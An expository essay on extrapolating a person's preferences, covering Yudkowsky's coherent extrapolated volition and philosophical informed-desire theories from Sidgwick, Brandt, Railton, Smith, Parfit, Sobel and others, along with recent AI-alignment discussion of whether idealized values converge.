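# Extrapolating a Person's Preferences: What Someone Would Want with More Knowledge, Better Reasoning and Different Company

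## What it means to extrapolate a person's wishes

To extrapolate a person's wishes is to work out what that person would want after some improvement, such as learning the relevant facts, thinking for longer or understanding their own motives. Moral philosophers have used the idea since at least Henry Sidgwick in 1874, mostly to define what is good for a person. AI theorists took it up in the 2000s because a very capable machine that acts for people needs some way to tell what they want, and their requests are an unreliable guide. Much of the vocabulary used in AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

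*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who faces two boxes, A and B, exactly one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in A, and asks a friend for A. The friend knows that it is in B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for A his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants B. A friend who hands over A and remarks that Fred got what he chose has not really helped him. The friend would do better to tell Fred where the diamond is, open both boxes, hand over B, quietly move the diamond to A, or let Fred make the mistake so that he takes more care next time.

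The case is easy because Fred's preference for box A is instrumental, meaning that he wants the box as a means to the diamond. His preference for the diamond is intrinsic, since he wants it (at least within the story) for its own sake. Correcting one false belief removes his wish for box A without changing what he cares about. The case would be harder if a year of study left him indifferent to diamonds, because the study would have changed his end as well as his means. It is much less obvious that the indifferent Fred's preferences represent those of the Fred who asked for the box.

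Yudkowsky gives four accounts of what goes wrong when Fred gets the empty box instead of box B, which holds the diamond. First, Fred is disappointed, and B would have made him happier. Second, he will predictably look back and wish he had chosen B. Third, he wanted "the box containing the diamond", under that description, all along. Fourth, he would have picked B if he had known where the diamond was. All four apply to Fred, but they are separate tests. A drug that made him delighted with an empty box would remove the disappointment and the regret, but he would still lack the diamond, and he would still have picked B had he known. Extrapolation relies mainly on the fourth test, what the person would have chosen under other conditions, although predictable regret is repeatedly used as evidence.

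### The formula for one person

Yudkowsky's essay proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what the extrapolated volitions of humanity agree on, a goal he calls coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He describes this, "in poetic terms", as what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster", were closer to being the people we want to be, and had done more of our growing up together. Further clauses deal with how to combine many people's wishes, but these four conditions also make sense for a single person.

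The example of Fred and the boxes illustrates knowing more. For thinking faster, Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, without learning anything new about the banana, this person would see and prefer a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky then goes far beyond an extra week of thought by extending "faster" to include "smarter", which might come from extra neurons or computing power.

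Being more the person one wished to be is harder to illustrate, and his example is correspondingly darker. Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve and has made up the rest. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. That hope would deepen over the years, even after he gave up the local myth about celestial beings in which he first expressed it. Model a Fred with less hatred, and this Fred repudiates the murder and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is no part of Fred's volition. (He would refuse to kill Steve in any case, on his own ethics. The question is only whether doing it would count as helping Fred.)

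The conclusion about Fred rests on his wish about his own wishes, which philosophers after Harry Frankfurt call a second-order desire, and doesn't require correcting any mistake about Steve. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, give a milder example in which Mary wants cake and also wants to stop wanting it. The conclusion about Fred therefore depends on which second-order desires he happens to have. If he longed to be more ruthless, the same procedure would leave him with fewer scruples.

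Yudkowsky includes the last of these clauses, on growing up together, because people form their wishes around other people, and he does not want to extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell.

Another clause of Yudkowsky's formula, that each volition be extrapolated as its owner would wish, also applies to a single person. The process therefore has to determine whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it can determine what his volition is. This looks circular, and Yudkowsky concedes part of the objection. Asking what Fred would mean by "wisdom" if he were wiser is no use, because the question already depends on what "wisdom" means. But one can ask what Fred would mean by it if he knew more and thought faster, and then put the question to that Fred again.

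Yudkowsky later gave a tidier list for the individual case in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. It describes three ways a person's wishes could change. The first is through more knowledge, as when a friend asks for orange juice but would accept lemonade on learning that the refrigerator has no orange juice. The second is through considering more arguments, as when someone wants revenge on the Capulets but would drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. The third is through self-knowledge. A campaigner against green shoes believes he acts out of goodness, but he would change his mind if a printout of his emotions showed him his bitterness towards the people who wear them.

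This list replaces the faster thinking of the 2004 version with the arguments that faster thinking would let a person consider. It also replaces the wish to be a better person with self-knowledge and some self-control, and Yudkowsky admits that self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others. Other people are no longer a separate item, though the long talk about revenge presumably requires another person.

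### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can go wrong even when its directions are settled. He calls the names ad hoc and expected to replace them with better ones.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and it also reflects how firm the steps leading to that wish were. Fred's actual decision is at distance zero. Box B is a short distance away, since Fred would agree as soon as someone told him. A wish at medium distance would seem obvious to him in hindsight, but only after long education and argument. Yudkowsky places the repudiated murder here. At long distance, the present person finds the wish incomprehensible rather than annoying or outrageous.

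Spread is how far the possible results differ. It is low if a person will predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, and higher if they have a 30 per cent chance of wanting one that depends on things nobody can compute. Improving a person can reduce spread or increase it. Someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person, which would reduce the spread. If someone is unsure what kind of person to become, that doubt affects many of their later choices and increases the spread.

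Muddle is contradiction within the person's own wishes. Yudkowsky's example is someone who would not want a banana if given one, but would complain indignantly if not given one. Fred is muddled if he refuses even to discuss the chance that the diamond is in B and is then bewildered to find A empty. Arbital has a case closer to what psychologists find in experiments, in which a person prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these choices, yet it seems odd to say that nobody could help such a person. One could offer all three toppings at once, see which the person enjoys most, or work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences run in a circle. If what they would ask for varies wildly with how the circle is explained, the attempt to clear up muddle has produced spread, and Yudkowsky falls back on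 the simpler kinds of help.

All three difficulties are mild when Fred chooses a box. They become severe when Yudkowsky instead extrapolates how Fred would write the code of an AI that is good for people. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need to learn whole disciplines and new skills, answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become more intelligent. Even a perfect crash course would take years. If the course were repeated many times with small accidents of history, the resulting Freds would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky also wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of these Freds, since they would have rejected so many of his people's beliefs.

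Some of Fred's present wishes still apply to the subject. He has no idea what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that fills the solar system with paperclips. So extrapolating what Fred would refuse can take few steps and give a firm answer, even when extrapolating what he would design takes many steps and gives scattered answers. Anyone judging whether Fred "has" an extrapolated volition therefore has to specify which question it concerns.

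### Extrapolation and idealization

Philosophers often start with a perfect version of a person instead of working out how learning more would change them. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) distinguish idealized agents from extrapolated ones. An idealized agent is a version of the person with certain perfections, such as knowledge of every logical truth and unlimited speed of thought, with no need to explain how the person acquired them. An extrapolated agent is what the person would be like after particular changes or experiences. This agent may still be quite imperfect, but it has to result from a definite process that starts with the original person.

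CEV is extrapolation in this sense. In 2004, Yudkowsky compared it to climbing a mountain from the foothills of the current self. Because the climb starts from Fred's current self, the result has a claim to be Fred's that a bare description of a flawless reasoner lacks. But different routes up may lead to different results. Calling a process extrapolation also doesn't guarantee that its result is Fred's. Yudkowsky points out that one could replace Fred with a potted plant, read messages in the waving of its leaves, and call that a volition-extrapolating process.

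He has described the process in two ways. In 2004 he asked what would happen if someone gave a person new knowledge, had the person think for a year, or watched how their opinions turned out after fifty years of growing up. In a later comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay, he started from a model that predicts a person's choices. The model correctly predicts that a man will drink a glass of bleach he mistakes for water. An AI then separates the man's values from his beliefs, replaces his beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again, which now predicts that he will choose water.

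The two descriptions give the same answer about the bleach. They could give different answers where learning changes what a person values, because swapping beliefs in and out holds the values fixed, whereas fifty years of growing up changes them. Yudkowsky's comment also allows the model more time and more knowledge of itself, which makes the two descriptions more similar but not equivalent. He doubted that either idealization or extrapolation, as Muehlhauser and Williamson define them, would be enough. He thought an accurate model of how a person decides would be messy, and he saw no simple way to get consistent values out of it.

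### Why AI designers took up the question

A friend who takes a request literally does limited damage, because friends have common sense and little power. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a "Golem Genie" that lacks common sense and can reshape the world at will. It follows instructions to the letter, like the golem in one story that polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. If told to satisfy human desires, the genie might rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground, because that desire is easy to satisfy. Muehlhauser and Helm think a sufficiently powerful AI would pose the same danger. Extrapolation is meant to prevent this particular result by changing a model of the person, rather than the person, to find out what the person would want.

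Arbital's everyday version is a request for orange juice from someone who does not know that the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous. Developers of current systems face many requests of this kind, usually with less at stake. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the AI company's 2026 statement of how its model Claude should behave, rejects "naive instruction-following" as an account of helpfulness and asks Claude to care about people's "deep interests and intentions". It also says Claude should treat people as adults who can determine what is good for them. Neither passage commits Anthropic to CEV, but together they raise the same tension as the case of Fred.

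Designers need more than the advice to look past the literal wish. In his comment, Yudkowsky compares them to someone writing a chess program, who gets no help from being told to make good moves. The programmer needs a definition of winning that a computer can check, and can then work on approximating it. The phrase "if he knew more" appealed to Yudkowsky in large part because it sounds closer to something a machine could compute than "what is good for him" does.

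### Finding out what people want, or defining what is good for them

Muehlhauser and Williamson also distinguish CEV from most related philosophical theories. Philosophers usually want to define what it is for something to be good for a person, and many do so through the advice of an ideal version of that person. Such a definition has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, so one convincing counterexample is a serious problem. CEV for a single person is instead a method an AI could use to find out, with reasonable accuracy, what is of value to that person. Because a method can tolerate some errors, an objection that defeats the definition may not defeat the method.

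The distinction between extrapolation as a definition and as a method of discovery is useful but not entirely clean. A method of discovery needs something to discover, and Yudkowsky has sometimes specified what that is. On the Arbital page, he identifies what a person means by "right" with that person's extrapolated volition. This is a definition, so it faces the objections to definitions. He was more guarded in 2004, when he wrote that the output of CEV would have no moral authority and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

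Recent critics challenge the same point. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) treats CEV as an example of the belief that something "true and deep" lies under people's disagreements and can be uncovered. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts CEV among its forerunners but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the move from actual to idealized preferences but objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down": whether an answer is correct still depends on what people would want, which nobody can settle without solving the whole problem of extrapolation. The same paper observes that "if we knew more" already presupposes a standard of accuracy, and that people can check accuracy against the world today. That seems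 right for Fred, whose friend can open the box, but it helps little with Fred's views on AI, which nobody can check in the same way.

There are three competing views about extrapolating a single person's wishes. The first is that a well-informed and careful version of a person shows what that person wants, or what would be good for them. The second is that a person has many such versions, which disagree, and that there is no neutral way to choose which one to follow. The third is that an improved version can advise the present person but not overrule them. The dispute depends on which facts to add and in what order, whether greater intelligence has the same effect as more information, and how much a person's wishes depend on the company they keep. It also depends on whether the person at the end of the process is still the one who began it, and whether anyone could check a prediction of what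 that person would want.

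## The view that a better-informed self shows what a person wants

Fred's friend is a better judge of the two boxes than Fred because the friend knows where the diamond is. Many philosophers appeal instead to what Fred himself would want if he had the friend's knowledge. They hold that these wishes would show what is good for him, without relying on anyone else's opinion of what diamonds are worth to him.

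Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, starts from two ordinary cases. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Another person would love pineapple but has no desire to taste it. So people can want things that would be bad for them and have no desire for things that would be good for them. Sobel defends subjectivism about well-being, the view that things are good for people because they have the right kind of desire for them. A subjectivist can't correct the woman by appealing to a list of things that are good for everyone, but can appeal to what she would want if she understood the marriage. The main attraction of this approach is that what she would want is still a fact about her own desires.

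### From Sidgwick to Lewis

Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, whose test for the better of two things was which one a person fully acquainted with both would prefer for its own sake, moral considerations aside. Henry Sidgwick gave the idea a fuller form in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He considers defining a person's good on the whole as what that person would now desire if they accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to them and adequately imagined what those consequences would be like. Sidgwick was not quite satisfied with this definition because he thought that people also find a dictate of reason in the calm desire for their own good, which a description of hypothetical desires leaves out. Later writers mostly dropped the dictate of reason because they hoped to explain what is good for someone without relying on an unexplained "ought".

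In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt imagines a person bringing the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, to see which desires fade. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and he called a desire rational if it would survive the process or arise from it. The process may use only information, not praise, reward or preaching. Brandt had in mind desires such as aversions that come from one untypical experience and cravings that early deprivation has exaggerated. Someone who grew up poor may still be unable to bear spending money, even though he knows he is now comfortable. Brandt thought that dwelling on this fact often enough would weaken the craving, though vividness may also affect desire in other ways.

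Sidgwick required complete foresight, whereas Brandt, as Murphy (1999) points out, required knowledge only of established facts. A real person could come close to meeting Brandt's standard, but a taste for a poisonous food could also pass it if nobody had yet discovered the poison.

Bernard Williams's best-known example is about reasons for action, but it has become a standard one for well-being too. In "Internal and External Reasons" (reprinted in *Moral Luck*, 1981), a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is actually petrol. Williams denies that the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, even though the man thinks he has one and his belief would explain his drinking it. A desire gives no reason for an act if the desire rests on a false belief, or if the person is wrong that the act would satisfy it. People can also have reasons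 they don't know about, because a fact they are unaware of connects an act with something they already care about.

Williams insisted that a reason must be one the person could reach by sound deliberation from existing motives, which he took to include loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation as well as desires. The informed Fred therefore has a claim to speak for Fred that a wise stranger lacks, because his conclusions come from motives Fred already has. But if sound deliberation from those motives could not lead Fred to study music, however well informed he is, then on Williams's view he has no reason to study it, even if music would enrich the lives of most people like him.

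David Lewis applied the test to desires about desires. In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), he distinguishes valuing something from desiring it. A thoughtful addict may desire his drugged daze without valuing it, because he does not desire to desire it. Mary, who wants cake and wants to stop wanting it, is in a milder version of his position. For Lewis, something is a value if we would be disposed to desire to desire it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it, which means grasping as completely as we can what it would be like for the thing to be so. He thought people already do a modest version of this whenever they try to work out whether something is worth wanting. He did not claim to know that everybody's dispositions would match.

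### Why informed desires seem to have authority

These theories have survived many counterexamples, often clever ones, and Loeb (1995) attributes this partly to two intuitions that support them. The motivational intuition is that a person's good must connect with what could move that person. If Fred understood opera completely and still felt nothing for it, it would be hard to see how opera could be part of his good. The epistemological intuition is that motives formed with knowledge seem better than those formed in ignorance. People express this intuition when they say they would never have wanted something had they known what it was like.

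A theory on which whatever people actually want is good for them satisfies the motivational intuition, since the woman's wish to marry certainly moves her, but not the epistemological one. A fixed list of goods may rest on excellent information and still include things that would never motivate some people. Informed desire appears to satisfy both intuitions, but they are in tension. Each added fact makes the informed self more knowledgeable but may also take that self further from anything that can move the actual person. Loeb, himself a critic, suspects that a fully informed counterpart would be too different from the person for its motives to be relevant.

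Informed desire also explains how someone can be wrong about what to value. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy Doggo to be happy. Doggo is actually a simple robot with no consciousness. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness in this way, though he would still care about the happiness of creatures that can be happy. We can say Alfred has made a mistake without supposing that there are facts about value independent of what he cares about.

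David Enoch has objected that subjectivists have no principled reason to move from actual desires to idealized ones. Sobel answers that the reason has always been obvious, because information gives people a more accurate idea of what their options would be like, so that their desires respond to the options and not to a false picture of them. He compares this to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. They can also run the test double-blind, so that nobody steers it towards an answer they already favour. Even with these controls, the winning flavour is the person's favourite because the person likes it.

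The comparison works well for flavours, because a person can learn nearly everything about a flavour from a spoonful and is much the same person afterwards. It is less convincing for a choice between careers or religions. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these theories as a "birds-eye point of view" that would take in a person's outlook in each life she might lead, including the outlooks she would have after choosing a religious life or various secular ones. Rosati doubted, as Sobel had in earlier work, that one mind could occupy all these points of view.

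### A precise definition

Peter Railton gave the most influential version in a 1986 article, "Moral Realism". He begins with an actual person, A, and imagines an idealized version, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about A's body, psychology, abilities, circumstances and history, and about the relevant laws of nature. A+ knows himself and his surroundings completely and vividly, and makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. A+ then reports what he would wish the ordinary A to want, or more broadly to aim at, if he himself were in A's actual position, rather than what he wants for himself as A+.

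Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, a common condition among tourists that is hard to notice in oneself. Milk is hard to digest and would worsen both his stomach and his dehydration. Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self, knows all this, as well as how little Lonnie would enjoy clear fluids and what would happen if he went without them. Lonnie-Plus might therefore want Lonnie to want clear fluids, or at least to act in a way that would satisfy that want.

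According to Railton, Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to have clear fluids because Lonnie has an objective interest in them, not the other way round. The facts that Lonnie-Plus draws on, such as Lonnie's constitution, his tastes, his capacity to acquire new tastes and the effects of different drinks, make it true that Lonnie has this interest. On Railton's account, something is good for Lonnie if and only if it would satisfy an objective interest of his. Railton compares a person with ideal knowledge of physics who assigns a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of radioactive decay. The person picks that figure because of the laws of physics, which don't depend on what the person picks. Lonnie-Plus likewise has the authority of an expert, though his subject includes Lonnie's own tastes.

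This also lets Lonnie learn about his interests without consulting an idealized self. In Railton's continuation of the story, Lonnie gives in to his craving, drinks the milk and gets worse. He comes across some 7-Up, drinks it and recovers. The next time he feels ill abroad, he may look for 7-Up again or for something similar, such as a local lime soda. After several trips on which he treats the same illness with clear liquids, he comes to want them for their own sake when he feels ill, and to dislike milk at those times. His interest has shaped his wants through ordinary trial and error. The process works because a bad choice of drink has noticeable effects within hours, which is not true of most important choices.

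Railton accepts that A+ might find several sets of wants for A equally appealing, in which case A has more than one best option. He admits a more serious worry, that neither the description of A+ nor the psychology of desire may be definite enough to settle what A+ would want. He replies that people do seem to know how someone's desires would change after a small change in belief, and that one could reach A+ by a long series of such changes. He adds that this holds only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, and calls that "a big 'if'".

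### Why the better self has to be an advisor

Railton's indirect question to A+ avoids a problem with the simpler view that a person's good is whatever their fully informed self wants for itself. Suppose Fred wants to see a film tonight and doesn't know when it starts. Looking up the time would be good for him, but a fully informed Fred already knows it and has no desire to look it up. The same is true of every kind of learning. A+ wants no more information because there is none left to get, so the simpler view implies that learning is never good for A. The view goes wrong because supposing Fred is fully informed removes the ignorance that made looking up the time worthwhile. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy.

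The problem disappears if the informed Fred advises the actual Fred instead of choosing for himself. He doesn't need to look up the film times, but he knows that the actual Fred does, so he wants him to look them up. Michael Smith, another defender of idealized desires, uses a case from Gary Watson to make the same point about self-control. A squash player has just lost badly and is so angry that if he walks over to shake hands, he will hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly rational version of him would shake hands, but would advise the actual player to leave the court, knowing how angry he is.

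Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows that adding conditions to a theory soon makes this repair necessary. The person needs information about the alternatives as well as the option itself, must be able to understand it, and perhaps must also have experienced each possible life and be rational about means and ends. The idealized person may then have little in common with the original. An uneducated labourer's informed self, for example, might have learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving difficult theorems. The informed self's wish to tackle another theorem is irrelevant to what would make the labourer's life good, but he might still have useful advice for the labourer.

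The repair does not remove every distortion. Railton conceded that A+ might be psychologically unable to put aside his own situation when imagining A's. Richard Chappell, in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), reports an example from a seminar. A's strongest desire is never to become stupider than he has been, and to die if he does. A+ shares this desire but is far cleverer than A, so he would see being in A's condition as the decline he dreads and would want to die. But A has not declined, and death is not in his interest.

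Chappell discusses two solutions. Elizabeth Harman suggested keeping A's desire about A, so that A+ wants only to be no stupider than A actually is. Chappell prefers to have A+ reason on the hypothesis that he is, and always has been, in A's condition. A+ still uses everything he knows, but doesn't count himself as having that knowledge. He might conclude that he should take a logic course, even though his logic is perfect. Either change solves the problem in the example, but both make the advisor more artificial, because he must set aside the improvements that qualified him to advise.

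Chappell also questions what the idealization achieves. If A+ gains only information and skill in choosing means, he keeps A's ultimate desires, and one could define A's good directly as whatever best satisfies those. When Chappell asked him about this, Railton replied that information can change ultimate desires too. Chappell then imagines a quirk of human psychology that makes anyone who learns all the facts about snails want to count blades of grass. The facts would cause this desire without giving anyone a reason for it. A defender can accept that counting blades of grass would then be good for people, and add that there is little reason to think human psychology works like this. A+ would also know where his odd desire came from and might well want to be rid of it. This seems a fair reply to the snail example, but most real changes of heart after learning something are harder to classify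 as reasoned or merely caused.

Another problem is that the informed self might be cruel, and want leisure for himself but hard labour for his actual counterpart. Shemmer argues that defenders of the advisor model rely on the advisor's good will, and on some standard for adjusting his desires to another person's circumstances. If they require him to be benevolent, they have to explain benevolence as wanting to promote the person's well-being, which is what they set out to define. Shemmer tries instead to require that the advice be reasonable, and that the advisor could in principle justify it to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. An informed self who had undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require could not then simply prescribe it. Shemmer thinks this is the most coherent version of Railton's view, but concludes that it no longer matches what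 people ordinarily mean by well-being.

Defining a person's good as what a benevolent advisor would want for them is circular, which is a serious fault in a definition. The circularity matters less if the aim is only to find out what is good for someone, because one can assume that the advisor is benevolent, as one does with a good doctor. But these theories then rely on benevolence for part of what information was supposed to provide.

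### Informed rather than perfectly informed

Some recent defenders give up the perfect advisor but still hold that information matters. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three kinds of preference. Actual preferences are those people have when they choose. Informed preferences are those they can form with accurate information and considered judgement. Ideal preferences are those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He regards the theory based on ideal preferences as extreme and untenable, and argues that many well-known objections to informed preferences apply only to ideal ones.

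On Fumagalli's account, information and consistency come in degrees, and how much of each a person needs may depend on the person and the choice. Satisfying a preference can make someone better off even if the preference is not fully informed and partly conflicts with their other preferences. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart needs to know that they are incompatible, but she doesn't need to have lived through every marriage open to her. Fumagalli defends this position mainly against economists and philosophers of science, some of whom object that talk of informed preferences assumes a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each fallible person.

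His version is much easier to apply, and it avoids the doubts about whether one mind could hold all of a person's possible lives. But somebody has to decide when a person knows enough. Critics already object that "complete information" can't be defined without value judgements, and "enough information" seems at least as hard to define without them. This hardly matters in easy cases like Fred's and Lonnie's, because each of them needs only one or two facts and it is obvious which ones.

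### Whether ideally rational people would all agree

These accounts allow two informed people to want different things. Lonnie-Plus recommends clear fluids because of facts about Lonnie, and another traveller might need something else. Some philosophers, however, claim that people would all ultimately want the same things if they were fully rational. If they are right, what a person's informed self wants would depend on more than that person's history.

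In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that what it is desirable for someone to do in given circumstances is what that person would want done in those circumstances if fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and also deliberates well, which for Smith includes not only choosing good means but also trying to fit separate desires into a more coherent and unified set. Smith also claimed that when people talk about reasons, they don't mean reasons that apply only to those who happen to have the right desires. They argue as if there were one answer to what anyone should do in a given situation. There can be one only if all fully rational people would want the same thing in that situation, so he took the idea of a reason to presuppose that they would. As evidence that they might, he pointed to entrenched disputes, such as the one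 over slavery, that argument had helped to settle. He accepted that if fully rational people would not all want the same thing, there are no reasons of the kind he describes.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit thought that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant non-normative facts, used the same concepts, understood and carefully considered the arguments, and were free of distorting influences. His claim is about beliefs rather than desires, and he rejected the idea that informed desires make things good. He needed this agreement because lasting disagreement among such people would cast doubt on anyone's ability to recognize truths about value. Parfit would therefore treat a better-informed person's beliefs as good evidence of what matters. However, even someone who recognized what matters might not want it.

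In her 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", Sharon Street replies by discussing what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. The most disturbing is a version of the emperor Caligula, borrowed from Allan Gibbard, whose sole ultimate aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has made no factual mistakes and his aims do not conflict with one another. Street thinks values come from the standpoint of someone who already values things, so she accepts that this Caligula has most reason to torture people when he can. She thinks this is less shocking than it sounds, because real people, including the historical Caligula, almost certainly have other concerns that would conflict with such an aim. In her view, anyone who lacked those concerns would be more like a visitor from another planet, and the rest of us could still condemn him, fight him and lock him up.

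Smith could answer that a Caligula who sought a properly unified set of desires would come to care about others as he cares about himself. But coherence alone seems unlikely to change him in this way, because a single-minded aim is about as unified as a set of desires can be. The case shows that consistency and information do not guarantee agreement among all possible minds, but it does not settle how far actual people, who start with many of the same concerns, would agree.

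*Convergence and Compromise* (2025) is an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, published by Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might shape the long-term future. They ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be moved to act on it. They expect AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, and could clear up many factual disagreements and plain errors of reasoning. They still think this convergence is unlikely.

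One of their arguments is that people who agree now might disagree if they had more power or reflected for longer. Nearly everyone values health, but health helps with almost any aim, so agreement about it shows little about ultimate aims. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences will both support curing diseases. With far more power to shape lives, the first might favour undifferentiated bliss in which hardly any preferences remain, which the second would not want. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so they may be like two walkers who set out from the same spot and have each gone ten metres. The walkers are still close together, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. This comparison assumes that reflection is at least partly a random walk. If something draws people's views in the same direction, as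 Smith and Parfit believed, more reflection could bring those views closer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are not persuaded by the history that encouraged Smith. Modern people see the change towards modern values as progress because their own values are a product of it. The change might have happened because certain countries happened to grow powerful, because industrial economies rewarded certain attitudes, or because trade and the threat of war encouraged conformity. None of these causes would make agreement likely to continue in a very different world. But argument may also have contributed, so the history is still weak evidence for Smith's view.

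MacAskill and Moorhouse then consider what follows from different views about morality itself. If there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks, most people may find them alien. People might avoid learning them, or might accept them and remain unmoved. If there are no such truths, each person can follow only an idealizing process that they endorse, and there is little reason to expect different processes to reach the same result. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted to maximize happiness, might disagree about which of a vast range of possible experiences are best. But people could agree on a great deal and still fall far short of the essay's very demanding standard, which is to reach one of the few futures that MacAskill and Moorhouse think would capture most of what is valuable.

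Some people would not treat their reflective self as an authority. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, someone buying his partner a birthday present suspects that after countless years of ethical reflection he could no longer justify giving the partner's interests any special weight. He may well buy the present anyway. Explaining the arguments to him would not always help, just as it would be hard to persuade a Sumerian priest that online privacy matters.

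MacAskill and Moorhouse add that idealization itself involves choices. A person has to decide how much consistency matters, how to weigh first intuitions against simple theories, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far to let reflection move them from their present wishes. They use these choices to explain why different people would reach different conclusions. But even one person, such as Fred, would face them all, and he could arrive at different informed selves depending on what he chose.

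## The view that one person has many ideal selves who disagree

If Fred could become any of several different informed selves, the question of what his informed self would want has several answers. Sobel (1994), who defended idealization with the ice cream test fifteen years later, argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that difficulties of this kind make full-information theories such as Brandt's and Railton's unworkable. He raised four objections, all about what the fully informed self would have to be like.

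### Sobel's four objections

People's outlooks change with age, so Fred has a different informed self at each stage of his life. Given every relevant fact, Fred at twenty might favour a life at sea, while Fred at sixty might favour a house near his grandchildren. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. A theorist could listen only to the informed Fred of a certain age, but would need a reason for picking that age. Combining the advice of all the Freds would require a rule for weighing one Fred's preferences against another's. Full information might bring them all into agreement, but a theorist would have to argue for that.

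Yudkowsky answered Sobel's objections in the online discussion where he gave the bleach example, and this one did not much trouble him. He had always intended CEV to evaluate a spread of possible results, and he thought the only limit on the number of voices was how many the hardware could model. His answer doesn't address how to handle disagreement among them.

Sobel also asks how anyone could become fully informed about a life. He argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. A man who has fought in a war, for example, can't then learn what growing old is like for a villager who has never experienced war, because he would still remember his own. Sobel concludes that the most plausible method is to live each life in turn, with amnesia in between, and to recover all the memories at the end.

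He finds two faults in this method. First, remembering a life among thousands of others is very different from living it. The villager may have looked forward all year to the harvest festival. The informed self, who also remembers composing symphonies and commanding armies, may recall every detail of the festival and find it trivial. The informed self may be correcting the villager's mistake, or may have lost the ability to appreciate what the villager enjoyed. Second, remembering so many lives might drive the informed self mad. A theorist could stipulate that he stays sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to Fred would stay sane, in which case Fred would have no advisor.

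Yudkowsky replied that an AI could apply Fred's extrapolated values to abstract models of his possible lives, so nobody would have to forget or remember anything. He found it much harder to answer the claim that some lives can be judged only from within. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that predictable craving as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather the AI judge the experience by his present values, including the value he places on satisfying his future selves' desires. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* defends nearly the opposite view, that what counts is how people feel about a life while leading it, not how they would have felt had they never led it. On this view, the villager's festival still counts as good for the villager even if the informed self would find it boring. But the view also seems to count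 the addict's enthusiasm, unless some further condition excludes it. Yudkowsky conceded that his own proposal moves Sobel's difficulty more than it resolves it, since the extrapolated values would still have to include concern for a future self's desires without simply taking them over.

Others reject the assumptions behind the amnesia method. The essayist Gwern surveys several replies in *Against utilitarianism*, including a 2006 doctoral thesis by Anton Tupa, who thought that knowing the facts about a life could be enough to judge it without taking up its point of view. Gwern himself replies that Sobel's argument requires an informed self that never errs. Without that requirement, someone who sometimes contradicts himself, or remembers a life imperfectly, may still give good advice. Gwern adds that the requirement would defeat every other moral theory too. If lives are treated as computer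 programs, Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, and being a good life would presumably be such a property.

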